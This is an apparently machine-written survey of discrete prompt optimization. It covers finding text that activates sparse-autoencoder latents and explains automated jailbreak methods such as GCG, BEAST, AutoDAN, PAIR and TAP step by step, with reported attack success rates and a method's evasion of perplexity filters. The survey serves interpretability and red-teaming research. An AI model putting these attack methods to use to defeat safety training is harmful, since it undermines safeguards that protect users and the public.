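# Discrete prompt optimization for interpretability and red-teaming of language models

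## Features, jailbreaks and the search problem they share

Discrete prompt optimization is an automated search for a sequence of tokens that, used as a prompt, scores highest on a chosen objective. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A person chooses how to score the prompts, and a program proposes some, runs them through the model, keeps the ones that score well, varies them and tries again.

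Two groups of researchers use discrete prompt optimization. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, search for text that strongly activates an internal feature to learn what the feature represents. Red-teamers search for inputs that make a system fail, to find and fix its weaknesses. Much of their effort goes into jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. The groups borrow each other's algorithms, so a better method for interpreting a model may also be a better method for attacking one. How often that happens affects what either group should publish.

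### Tokens, activations and latents

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, is a common test bed in this research. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the model's vocabulary as 256,128 tokens. The model looks up each token of a prompt in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of 2,304 numbers. Twenty-six layers then transform these lists, and the intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

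Nearly all of this arithmetic is smooth, so a program can calculate how a tiny change in one number would affect a later one. The gradient is the set of these rates of change. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Prompt search keeps the weights fixed and may use gradients to work out how to change the input.

Neurons, the individual units in a layer, are the obvious internal parts to study, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, a working hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), is that a model represents each feature (a property of the input) as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular combination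 of many neurons. Directions that are almost at right angles interfere only a little, so a model can represent many more features than it has neurons. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network that learns to split activations into many rarely active parts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two equations. For an activation vector x, an encoder computes

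f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and a decoder rebuilds the original from the result:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The W's and b's are learned. In their version, σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the number of nonzero entries, so only a handful are active on any one token. Each entry of f(x) is an SAE latent. The released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have between about 16,000 and about a million latents.

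Lieberum and colleagues distinguish a "latent", which is whatever SAE training produces, from a "feature", which is something the model itself is supposed to represent. Whether a given latent matches a feature is an empirical question. In 2024 they called SAEs an immature technique. Google has since released a larger suite for its Gemma 3 models, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues document in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), although Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on such tools.

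### Why anyone wants text that activates a latent

The latents of a trained SAE come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. The standard approach is to run a large text corpus through the model and collect each latent's maximally activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly. When Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, the top passages for one latent were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. *DECODE* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", from which a reader can guess that it tracks misspellings. Language models now often do this guessing.

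The weakness of this approach is that a corpus contains only what people happened to write. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested it on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to track dated historical events, and in novels, people pulling objects out of coats and briefcases. Convincing patterns are also easy to find. Two annotators agreed that they saw a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

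SAE latents ought to be cleaner than BERT's neurons, but they still have a milder version of the problem. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that a latent's top passages are often so similar that the model writing the explanation focuses too much on their shared wording. The paper added randomly sampled passages to counter this.

A search that constructs inputs isn't limited to the text in a corpus. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, studied a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that fires on "i.e." and on "for example". Their search found that the neuron fires even more strongly on the two run together, which hardly anyone writes, and that it also fires on the typo "exmaple". One pass over a corpus covers thousands of latents at once, while a search must be run separately for each, so searching is worthwhile when only a few latents matter.

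Sometimes a few latents matter a great deal. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, for latents that mediate behavior such as refusal, text that raises or lowers a latent's activation could show before deployment the circumstances in which a model would behave badly. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and to security holes in code, but they warned against reading much into this, since a model can represent lying without ever doing it.

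### Safety training and jailbreaks

After a model has learned from raw text, its developers train it further to be a helpful and harmless assistant. For Gemma 2 this meant supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on human preferences, scores its replies. One aim of this training is to make the model decline harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an after-the-fact repair to a model that can already produce harmful content, which is why jailbreaks are possible.

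People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, usually as elaborate scenarios. Finding jailbreaks is one part of red-teaming, which a 2023 US executive order described broadly as using "adversarial methods to identify flaws and vulnerabilities", including ones no attacker has thought to exploit.

Zou and colleagues automated jailbreaking by leaving the user's request unchanged and having a program search for a string of tokens to append to it. The program maximizes the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request and restating it, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. Targeting one complete forbidden answer would work poorly, because an answer can be worded in many ways and the resulting string would fit only a single request. The restatement matters because a search aimed only at a first word of agreement could succeed by changing the subject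 to something harmless. The score is a proxy for what the attacker wants, so a search can raise it without getting the model to give a forbidden answer.

### The shared problem and its size

Let V be the vocabulary and t = (t₁, …, tₙ) a prompt of n tokens. Both groups are looking for

t* = the t in Vⁿ that maximizes S(t),

and they differ in the score S.

| | Search for a feature | Search for a jailbreak |
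|---|---|---|
| Score S(t) | f(t), the activation of a chosen latent on t | log p(y \| t), the log-probability of a chosen reply y |
| Where the target lies | Inside the model | In the model's output |

A latent has an activation at every token of the prompt, so the researcher has to reduce these activations to one number. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the value at the last token; an average over the prompt is another option. The probability of a reply is the product of each token's probability given everything before it, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

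Thompson and colleagues think the two tasks differ mainly in where the target is located. The distinction is not sharp, since they also searched for prompts that make one particular next token likely, which they describe as an easier form of an attack. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a successful jailbreak can be worth hours of computing because it may work in many contexts, whereas a latent exists in only one model and each latent needs its own search.

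There are too many possible prompts to test them all. With Gemma 2's vocabulary, there are 256,128¹⁰ ten-token prompts, or about 10⁵⁴. A computer that tested a billion a second would need more than 10²⁷ times the age of the universe. Even a single search step that tests every one-token change to a ten-token prompt takes about 2.6 million runs of the model.

### Fluency, access and success

Most of those 10⁵⁴ prompts are gibberish. Researchers often want fluent text because a person can interpret it, it is more likely to appear in real use, and attacks that use it are harder to detect. They commonly measure fluency with cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If the tokens of a three-token text get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08,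 and the cross-entropy is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. Here it is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Real text is less predictable than that. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token snippets of the Pile, a large text collection, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40) with a standard deviation of 1.1. They count anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary. Graham and colleagues accept a range from 3 to 9. They set a lower limit because very low values often mean that the text repeats one word. On a subset of examples, their measure had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of fluency. However, a cross-entropy of 9 is almost five standard deviations above the Pile mean and corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. The two studies used different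 models and texts, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the range that Graham and colleagues accept as fluent clearly includes a good deal of strange text.

A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights, activations and gradients, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. Measuring a latent's activation requires white-box access, even if the candidate prompts come from elsewhere. Jailbreaking a model does not require it. Zou and colleagues ran their search on small open models, then tried the resulting prompts on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see.

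Researchers can evaluate a feature search by comparing the activation it reaches with that of the maximally activating examples. Jailbreaks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge (a person, a model or a simple rule) decides that the attack produced the forbidden output. This rate depends heavily on the judge's criterion. Against Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, Zou and colleagues reported success on 99 of 100 requests when the model had to attempt the harmful behavior, and on 88 of 100 in a test where it had to reproduce a given string exactly.

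### From images to text

Feature visualization, which began with image models, means constructing an input that maximizes a chosen internal activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) do this by gradient ascent. They start from random noise, compute the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. This works because a pixel can change from green to red in small steps, and every intermediate result is still an image.

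Without constraints, however, the procedure mostly produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Olah and colleagues connect this noise to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool image classifiers, so the two uses were already closely related in vision. Remedies include penalizing the noise, shifting or rotating the image between steps to remove fragile patterns, and restricting the search to images that are plausible under a separate generative model. Strong constraints produce realistic images but make it unclear what came from the network and what came from the constraint, and fluency penalties on text have the same problem.

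Image researchers also kept looking at real examples. One optimized picture suggested that a neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. A set of optimized pictures that the researchers had pushed to differ from each other suggested that it responded to fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported the second interpretation, since they included a spoon of roughly the right color and texture.

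Gradient ascent can't be applied directly to text because no series of small steps leads from the word "green" to the word "red". A program can gradually adjust the embeddings instead, but it must end on embeddings that belong to actual tokens. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* and found that the optimized embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Replacing the optimized embeddings with the nearest words lost the advantage, and plain corpus search did better.

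Another of their methods, the Gumbel-softmax trick, did work. It feeds the model a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, and gradually forces the mixture to concentrate on one word per position. On a small model trained on image captions, it beat corpus search. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best corpus phrase was about horses and reached an activation of 9.45. The optimized phrase reached 13.32 and mixed horse words with motorcycle words, a connection the corpus phrase didn't show.

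The success did not carry over to BERT. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) started the same kind of search from one of the ten most activating sentences in a corpus, and the search often failed to get back even to its starting activation. Bäuerle and Wexler offer two explanations. The mixture can discard a good word early and never recover it, as in one run where the search dropped "hands", the best word available, in favor of word fragments that did little to activate the neuron. Also, the neighbors of a strongly activating word may not activate the neuron much themselves, as they found around the word "for", so the gradient does not lead the search toward the good word. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a larger attempt, with single-word inputs for 924 BERT neurons, and presents it as a cautionary tale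 about interpreting single neurons at all. The poor results on BERT could therefore come from the search method or from the choice of neurons as targets.

An alternative search method keeps the prompt made of real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps for testing. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues built for jailbreaks, works this way. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to do feature visualization on text.

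## Token-by-token search with gradients and with populations of prompts

Testing every possible one-token change at each step would take far too long, so gradient-guided methods use the gradient to estimate the effect of each swap, which takes little compute, and then run the model only on the promising ones. Other methods don't use the gradient and instead take candidates from the model's own predictions or from pieces of prompts that have already scored well. The algorithms share many ideas, so this section describes them roughly in the order they were developed.

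### Estimating the effect of a swap

Almost every gradient-guided search uses an estimate first developed to attack text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a small network that sorted news stories by topic and processed text one character at a time. Changing one letter of "mood" switched its label for a story about a South African township from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimate to rank every possible change without running the network on each one. The ranking took only one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

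The same trick works on tokens. Suppose the token at some position has the embedding e, and let g be the gradient of the score S with respect to that embedding. Each entry of g is the rate at which S would change if the matching entry of e increased. Swapping in a token with embedding e′ moves the input by e′ − e, so if S were a straight-line function, the gain would be

S(new prompt) − S(old prompt) ≈ (e′ − e) · g,

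where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, write the estimate in this form, except that they minimize a loss, so they look for the most negative value.

This example uses embeddings with two entries, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. The current token's embedding is (1, 0), the gradient is (−1, 2), and the vocabulary contains three alternative tokens.

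| Candidate | Embedding e′ | Difference e′ − e | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1.8 |
| C | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | never measured |

A search with a shortlist of two drops C and runs the model on A and B. The true gains are 0.5 for A and 1.8 for B, so the search keeps B even though A had the higher estimate. The estimate therefore only needs to get a good token onto the shortlist. If C's true gain were 5, the search would still miss it, because no later step corrects a bad shortlist.

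The estimate goes wrong because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding, and swapping tokens makes a large one. The farther apart the two embeddings are, the less reliable the linear estimate becomes. In the example, A is 1.41 units from the current token and B is 1 unit away, so the prediction for A is unsurprisingly worse. Cardoso and colleagues found the estimate quite noisy on real latents.

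Ranking the whole vocabulary takes one such multiplication per token, and in the models that Wallace and colleagues used, this took less compute than a forward pass. Many papers instead describe the calculation with a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking the token up, but unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. The gradient's entry for each candidate is e′ · g. This leaves out e · g, which is the same for every candidate at that position, so the order doesn't change. In the example, the values become 2, 1 and −1 instead of 3, 2 and 0.

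### From AutoPrompt to GCG

Wallace and colleagues used the estimate to find short strings that mislead a model regardless of the text they are added to. They started with a filler such as "the" repeated several times, then improved each position from left to right. They wanted to analyze models as well as attack them. Adding the word "nobody" to one sentence of a pair made a model label more than 99% of valid inferences as contradictions, which helped confirm that such models had learned shortcuts from biases in their training data.

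*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searched for trigger tokens to find out what a model had already learned, rather than to attack it. It turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions, so the model needed no further training. To test for an understanding of sentiment, it gave the model a film review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and compared the probabilities of positive and negative words in the blank. The search changed one trigger position at a time. It computed the gradient over a batch of reviews, shortlisted the k tokens with the best predicted effect, ran the model with each of them on a separate batch, and kept the best.

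For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the best trigger was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Evidently a trigger can work very well even when people can't tell from reading it why it works.

ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent, searches for a prompt and an output together. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, designed it for auditors who can describe a bad behavior but can't say exactly what the model would write. An auditor might ask for any French prompt that the model continues in English. The score is the sum of how well the pair fits the description and the log-probability of the output given the prompt. At each position of the prompt and the output in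 turn, ARCA ranks every token in the vocabulary, scores the top k exactly and keeps the best.

Jones and colleagues changed the ranking in two ways. One change accounts for how likely a candidate output token is after the text before it. The gradient of the log-probability at an output position reflects only how the token affects later tokens, so it is zero at the last output position. A single forward pass gives the missing probabilities exactly for every token in the vocabulary, and ARCA adds them to the estimate.

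ARCA also averages the gradient over several randomly chosen tokens, whereas AutoPrompt measures it only at the current token. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging reduces noise and makes the estimates more accurate for distant parts of the vocabulary. They tested this indirectly by fixing the output in advance, which leaves averaging as the only important difference between the two methods. On GPT-2, among three-token outputs that at least one method produced, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and a method based on the Gumbel-softmax trick, which had failed on BERT, 4%.

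Zou and colleagues built GCG by making a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt. At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests replacement tokens only there, while GCG tests replacements sampled from all the positions it may change.

1. Run the model on the current prompt followed by the target reply, and compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability of that reply. A backward pass then gives a gradient for every vocabulary token at every position that the search may change.
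2. At each of those positions, shortlist the k tokens with the best predicted effect.
3. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, choose one position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all B copies to get their exact losses.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the current prompt, and return to step 1 until T rounds have passed.

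Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is called "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time and "greedy" because it keeps the best copy. Zou and colleagues optimized 20 tokens, shortlisting 256 replacements per position (k) and testing 512 copies per round (B) for 500 rounds (T), which makes 256,000 tests in a full run. With a vocabulary as large as Gemma 2's, each round would have about 5.1 million possible one-token swaps. GCG would shortlist 5,120 of them and test at most 512, or about one in 10,000 of the total.

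The published algorithm replaces the current prompt with the best of the 512 copies even when all of them are worse, so the prompt can get worse for a while. This probably helps occasionally, because it moves the search off a prompt that none of the sampled swaps improve.

With the same number of tests per round, GCG did much better than AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues call the size of the difference surprising but don't explain it in detail. A plausible reason is that AutoPrompt picks one position per round and wastes the round if that position has no good swap at the time.

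GCG can also look for one string that works on many requests by adding up the losses and gradients across them. It first limits the length of each gradient so that no single request dominates. Zou and colleagues got better results when they started with one request and added another each time the string worked on all the current ones. The sums can also include losses and gradients from several models, as long as the models divide text into the same tokens.

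To speed up each round, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's activations partway through a forward pass. The formula was fitted beforehand on prompts from earlier GCG runs. The rest of GCG stayed the same, including the exact tests, so a poor prediction could only worsen the shortlist. The modified search handled about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second as ordinary GCG, with similar success rates.

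That speedup implies that computing the gradient had taken between a third and two-thirds of the running time, but Zou and colleagues report that testing candidates takes by far the most computation. The two set-ups presumably differ in how many candidates they test per gradient, so the saving would be smaller for anyone who tests many. The formula is also specific to one model, one objective and one kind of prompt, and anyone who changes these may have to fit it again.

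### EPO and the price of fluency

GCG optimizes its score and nothing else, and the result is usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues wanted prompts that a person could interpret, so EPO subtracts a penalty for text that a language model finds unpredictable:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × (mean cross-entropy of t).

Here f(t) is again the activation of the chosen feature, and λ is the amount of activation that offsets one unit of cross-entropy. Both terms are differentiable, so the gradient that EPO uses to make its shortlists reflects fluency as well as activation. A different model can measure fluency, provided it uses the same tokens as the model under study. Thompson and colleagues found that a larger model produced prompts that were easier for people to understand but required more computation.

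Suppose a plain prompt has an activation of 3 and a cross-entropy of 4, and a strange prompt has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 9. Their scores are 3 − 4λ and 8 − 9λ. At λ = 0.5 the strange prompt scores higher, with 3.5 against 1. At λ = 2 the plain prompt does, with −5 against −10. The ranking flips at λ = 1, where both score −1, because the strange prompt has five more units of both activation and cross-entropy.

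The right λ depends on the feature and on how strange a prompt the researcher will accept, and neither is easy to know in advance. EPO therefore tries a range of values at once. It keeps a population of M prompts, each in a slot with its own λ. In each round, EPO computes a gradient for every prompt and shortlists k tokens at each position. It then creates r children of each prompt by swapping one token at a time. Each slot takes whichever of the M × r children scores best under its λ.

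One child may fill several slots. Thompson and colleagues got substantially worse results when they forbade this. Their experiments used prompts of 12 tokens, with M = 8, r = 32, k = 512 and 300 rounds, and the eight values of λ were evenly spaced on a log scale from 0.1 to 10. Four of these values are below 1 and four are above it, so if the plain and strange prompts from the example were the only candidates, each would fill four slots.

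The output is a set of prompts along a trade-off curve, from fluent text with a modest activation to gibberish with a high one, and the researcher chooses among them afterwards. Thompson and colleagues call this curve the Pareto frontier, meaning the prompts that no other prompt beats on both counts. Selection by a weighted sum can miss some of these prompts. Suppose a third prompt has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 7. Neither of the others beats it on both counts, but it outscores the plain prompt only when λ is below 2/3 and the strange prompt only when λ is above 1.5. No λ meets both conditions, so it would never be selected for any slot. A researcher who wants such intermediate prompts has to retrieve them from the record of tested candidates.

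GCG is the special case of EPO with one slot and λ = 0. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty and leaves only the raw score. With one slot, the single prompt has r children, which correspond to GCG's B copies, and the best child replaces it. Thompson and colleagues expected EPO to be useful for attacks too.

Both methods often get stuck. For this reason, EPO restarts its population every 30 rounds. It draws a λ at random from between 0.667 and 6, keeps the one prompt that scores best under that λ, and discards the other seven. The curve is much worse immediately afterwards, since a single prompt now has to supply everything, but within about ten rounds it is typically better at every point than it was before. (For GCG a restart would do nothing, because its population has only one member.)

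Restarts help, but the outcome still depends heavily on chance. In 60 runs on the same neuron from different random starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One cause is that some words consist of two tokens. Replacing only one of them produces a broken word, which raises the cross-entropy and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects the change even when replacing both would improve the prompt. Thompson and Sklar later extended EPO so that it could also insert a token, delete one, or make a "logit-swap", which replaces a token with one sampled from the model's own predictions for that position.

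### Search without gradients

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) introduces BEAST, a method that uses no gradients. BEAST builds a prompt from left to right, whereas GCG revises a complete one. To build the prompt, BEAST uses beam search, a standard technique that extends several partial solutions in parallel and regularly discards the worst.

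BEAST begins with the user's request and samples k₁ different tokens from the model's predictions of what comes next. Each token starts a string, and these strings form the beam. For every string in the beam, BEAST samples k₂ next tokens, which gives k₁ × k₂ longer strings. It scores them all, keeps the best k₁ and repeats until the strings reach the chosen length. BEAST returns the best-scoring string it has found, which may be shorter than the full length.

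No penalty for strange text is necessary, because every token comes from the model's own predictions. Sadasivan and colleagues set k₁ and k₂ to the same number, which controls most of the trade-off. A larger number means more tests per step and a choice that includes less likely tokens, so the score tends to improve while speed and readability get worse. They report that BEAST is 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks. Cardoso and colleagues point out that when the score is the activation of a latent, the forward pass that scores a string also produces the predictions for its next token, which saves further computation.

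The drawback of BEAST is that it never revises tokens it has already added, so once every string in the beam shares a poor opening, the search can only extend it.

Genetic algorithms also need no gradients, and they can change a prompt much more drastically. A genetic algorithm scores a population of prompts and makes new ones from the best, usually by crossover and mutation. Crossover joins part of one prompt to part of another. If the parents are "warm bread and cheese" and "cold soup with rice", cutting both after the second word gives "warm bread with rice" and "cold soup and cheese". Mutation makes small random changes. Crossover can replace half a prompt at once, which avoids the problem of two-token words. Despite "evolutionary" in its name, EPO does not use crossover, since each new prompt has only one parent.

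Lapid et al. and Liu et al. both applied genetic algorithms to jailbreaks in 2023, and Sadasivan et al. class both methods as black-box. How well that label fits any genetic search depends on how the search scores prompts, since the algorithm itself needs only a number for each one. Rating the model's replies with a judge requires only their text, but computing the probability of a chosen reply requires the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

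AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues, starts from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Sadasivan and colleagues attribute this to the genetic algorithm's need for a good initial population. That makes sense, because if the model refuses every prompt in the population, the scores may barely differ, leaving little basis for selection. AutoDAN also relies on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4. Running it on 50 requests with a limit of two minutes cost Sadasivan and colleagues $10.25.

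Zhu and colleagues published a different method in the same year and also called it AutoDAN, so a success rate for "AutoDAN" is hard to interpret without knowing which method was tested. Their method builds a readable string from left to right, as BEAST does, but ranks tokens by a combination of the gradient and a separate fluency term. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, it took more than an hour per request against the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

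### Combining the methods in ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT for SAE latents after finding that earlier methods failed on them. GCG's results depended a good deal on the starting prompt, and even runs from the same prompt often gave very different results. GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different latents. ADAPT therefore uses beam search to find good starting prompts, then improves them by swapping tokens.

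The beam search starts from a large set of single tokens (5,000 in the main experiments) and runs separately in several groups, each with its own beam. Unlike BEAST, it also inserts tokens in the middle of a prompt. This helps because Cardoso and colleagues read the latent's activation at the last token. If a latent fires only on the token "foo", a search that can only append must keep adding "foo" to keep the activation high, and it ends up with "foo foo foo". Inserting tokens earlier in the prompt leaves the "foo" at the end and improves what comes before it.

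In each round of its main loop, ADAPT randomly chooses between GCG's gradient-guided swap and the logit-swap from the extended EPO, with equal probability in the experiments. The logit-swap samples a replacement token from the model's predictions given the preceding text. The two operations tend to propose different tokens. The gradient can favor a token that no one would write there, while the model's predictions favor tokens that fit the preceding words, whether or not they help activate the latent. If a prompt is still below the target length, ADAPT inserts a sampled token instead of replacing one.

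ADAPT then chooses which candidates survive, using rules meant to stop one lucky prompt from taking over. It compares candidates with others in the same group, so the groups stay separate unless the user chooses a point at which to merge them. The experiments used three groups, each with two guaranteed slots for its best prompts. All the groups competed for the remaining slots, which went to the candidates that had improved most on their group's previous best. No group could hold more than twice its proportional share of these shared slots. There were four of them before a round of gradient swaps and fourteen before a round of logit-swaps, which need no backward pass and so leave computing time for more prompts.

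EPO's population offers less protection. Cardoso and colleagues observe that it quickly fills with slight variations on a single prompt, each at a different point on the trade-off between activation and fluency. Most of the computation then goes into one part of the search space.

ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but it applies the penalty late. The weight in round t is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid))),

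an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, reaches half its maximum at round t_mid and then levels off. The constant s sets how sharply it rises. The user can also set a threshold, so that only cross-entropy above the threshold counts against a prompt. Early on, the search can pass through strange text on the way to something better, and it comes under pressure to tidy up only once it has found a strong activation. At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest raw activation, regardless of the penalty.

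### Access, cost and typical failures

The table gives the work per step at the settings in the original papers, where "test" means a forward pass on one candidate.

| Method | Access needed | Work per step | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 1 gradient and 512 tests | Gibberish, and results that depend on the starting prompt |
| EPO | Weights and gradients | 8 gradients and 256 tests | A population of near-copies, and words made of two tokens |
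| BEAST | Token probabilities and the score | k₁ × k₂ tests | A poor opening that it cannot revise |
| Genetic search | The score | 1 test per new prompt | Weak starting prompts |
| ADAPT | Weights and gradients | Tests in every round, gradients in about half | A rare trigger that is missing from the starting tokens |

The last entry for ADAPT is an inference from its design. Its five thousand starting tokens are only about 2% of Gemma 2's vocabulary, and if a latent fires on a single unusual token, there may be no signal to guide the search until it happens to try that token.

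Step times differ between methods, and a method with fast steps may need more of them. A complete EPO run by Thompson and colleagues took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor and made 76,800 tests on the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG, BEAST, EPO and ADAPT on the same hardware with the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, and each run took roughly 80 seconds. BEAST needed only ten steps and no gradients, so they could give it 4,096 tests per step.

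A researcher studying a latent needs white-box access anyway, so avoiding gradients with BEAST only saves time. A red-teamer testing a commercial chatbot can't access its gradients, so the only options are to search using the chatbot's replies alone or to hope that a GCG string from an open model transfers.

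## Inputs written by language models

Token-by-token search builds or revises a prompt in small steps, whereas a language model can write a whole prompt at once. The resulting prompt usually reads naturally, can differ from the previous attempt in every word, and requires no gradients. But the writing model needs guidance on what to write, which can come from a description of the target, the results of earlier attempts, or training.

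### Writing from a description

Graham and colleagues tried the simplest version on SAE latents. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a latent's maximally activating examples, along with its description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs latents. They asked the model to note the examples' shared themes and style, then write one or two sentences that would activate the latent strongly. GPT-4o received no feedback on how strongly its sentences activated the latent.

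The sentences were fluent, but they usually activated the latent less than the corpus examples GPT-4o was imitating. Sometimes this was because the latent's description was misleading. For example, one latent fires mostly on the number "1", but its description didn't make this clear, and GPT-4o's sentences missed the pattern. The corpus examples can also be misleading. For another latent, they suggested recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

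The same dependence makes model-written text a good way to check an explanation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a model write varied sentences of 15 to 30 words from a latent's explanation alone. If the explanation is accurate, the sentences should activate the latent.

### Revising jailbreaks after feedback

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a loop involving an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker writes the prompts and can learn from its failed attempts.

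1. The attacker writes a prompt meant to obtain a given forbidden output, with a short assessment of how it improves on the last one.
2. The target replies, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, with up to three attempts in each, so PAIR could query the target at most 90 times. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of 100 requests and averaged ten queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000 queries per request. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in queries, because each PAIR query produces a reply of up to 150 tokens and the count leaves out the attacker's computation. PAIR was still faster, taking 34 seconds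 on average while GCG took 1.8 hours. In a separate check, the judge missed about half of real jailbreaks, which may partly explain why GCG did much worse here than in its developers' tests.

Fluency helped PAIR get past a filter that rejects text with high perplexity. With the filter in place, its success rate against Vicuna fell only from 88% to 81%, while GCG's fell from 56% to 3%. PAIR did less well against models with stronger safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. (All of these models are now several generations old.)

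Much of PAIR's success seems to come from trying many different openings rather than from using feedback to improve any one of them. PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and further attempts added less and less. In conversations of more than 50 attempts, success rates dropped because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) presents Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which combines the two. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers and keeps the best prompts for the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search over prompts. TAP is therefore related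 to BEAST, but each step of its search adds a whole prompt instead of a token. PAIR corresponds to a single branch of the tree.

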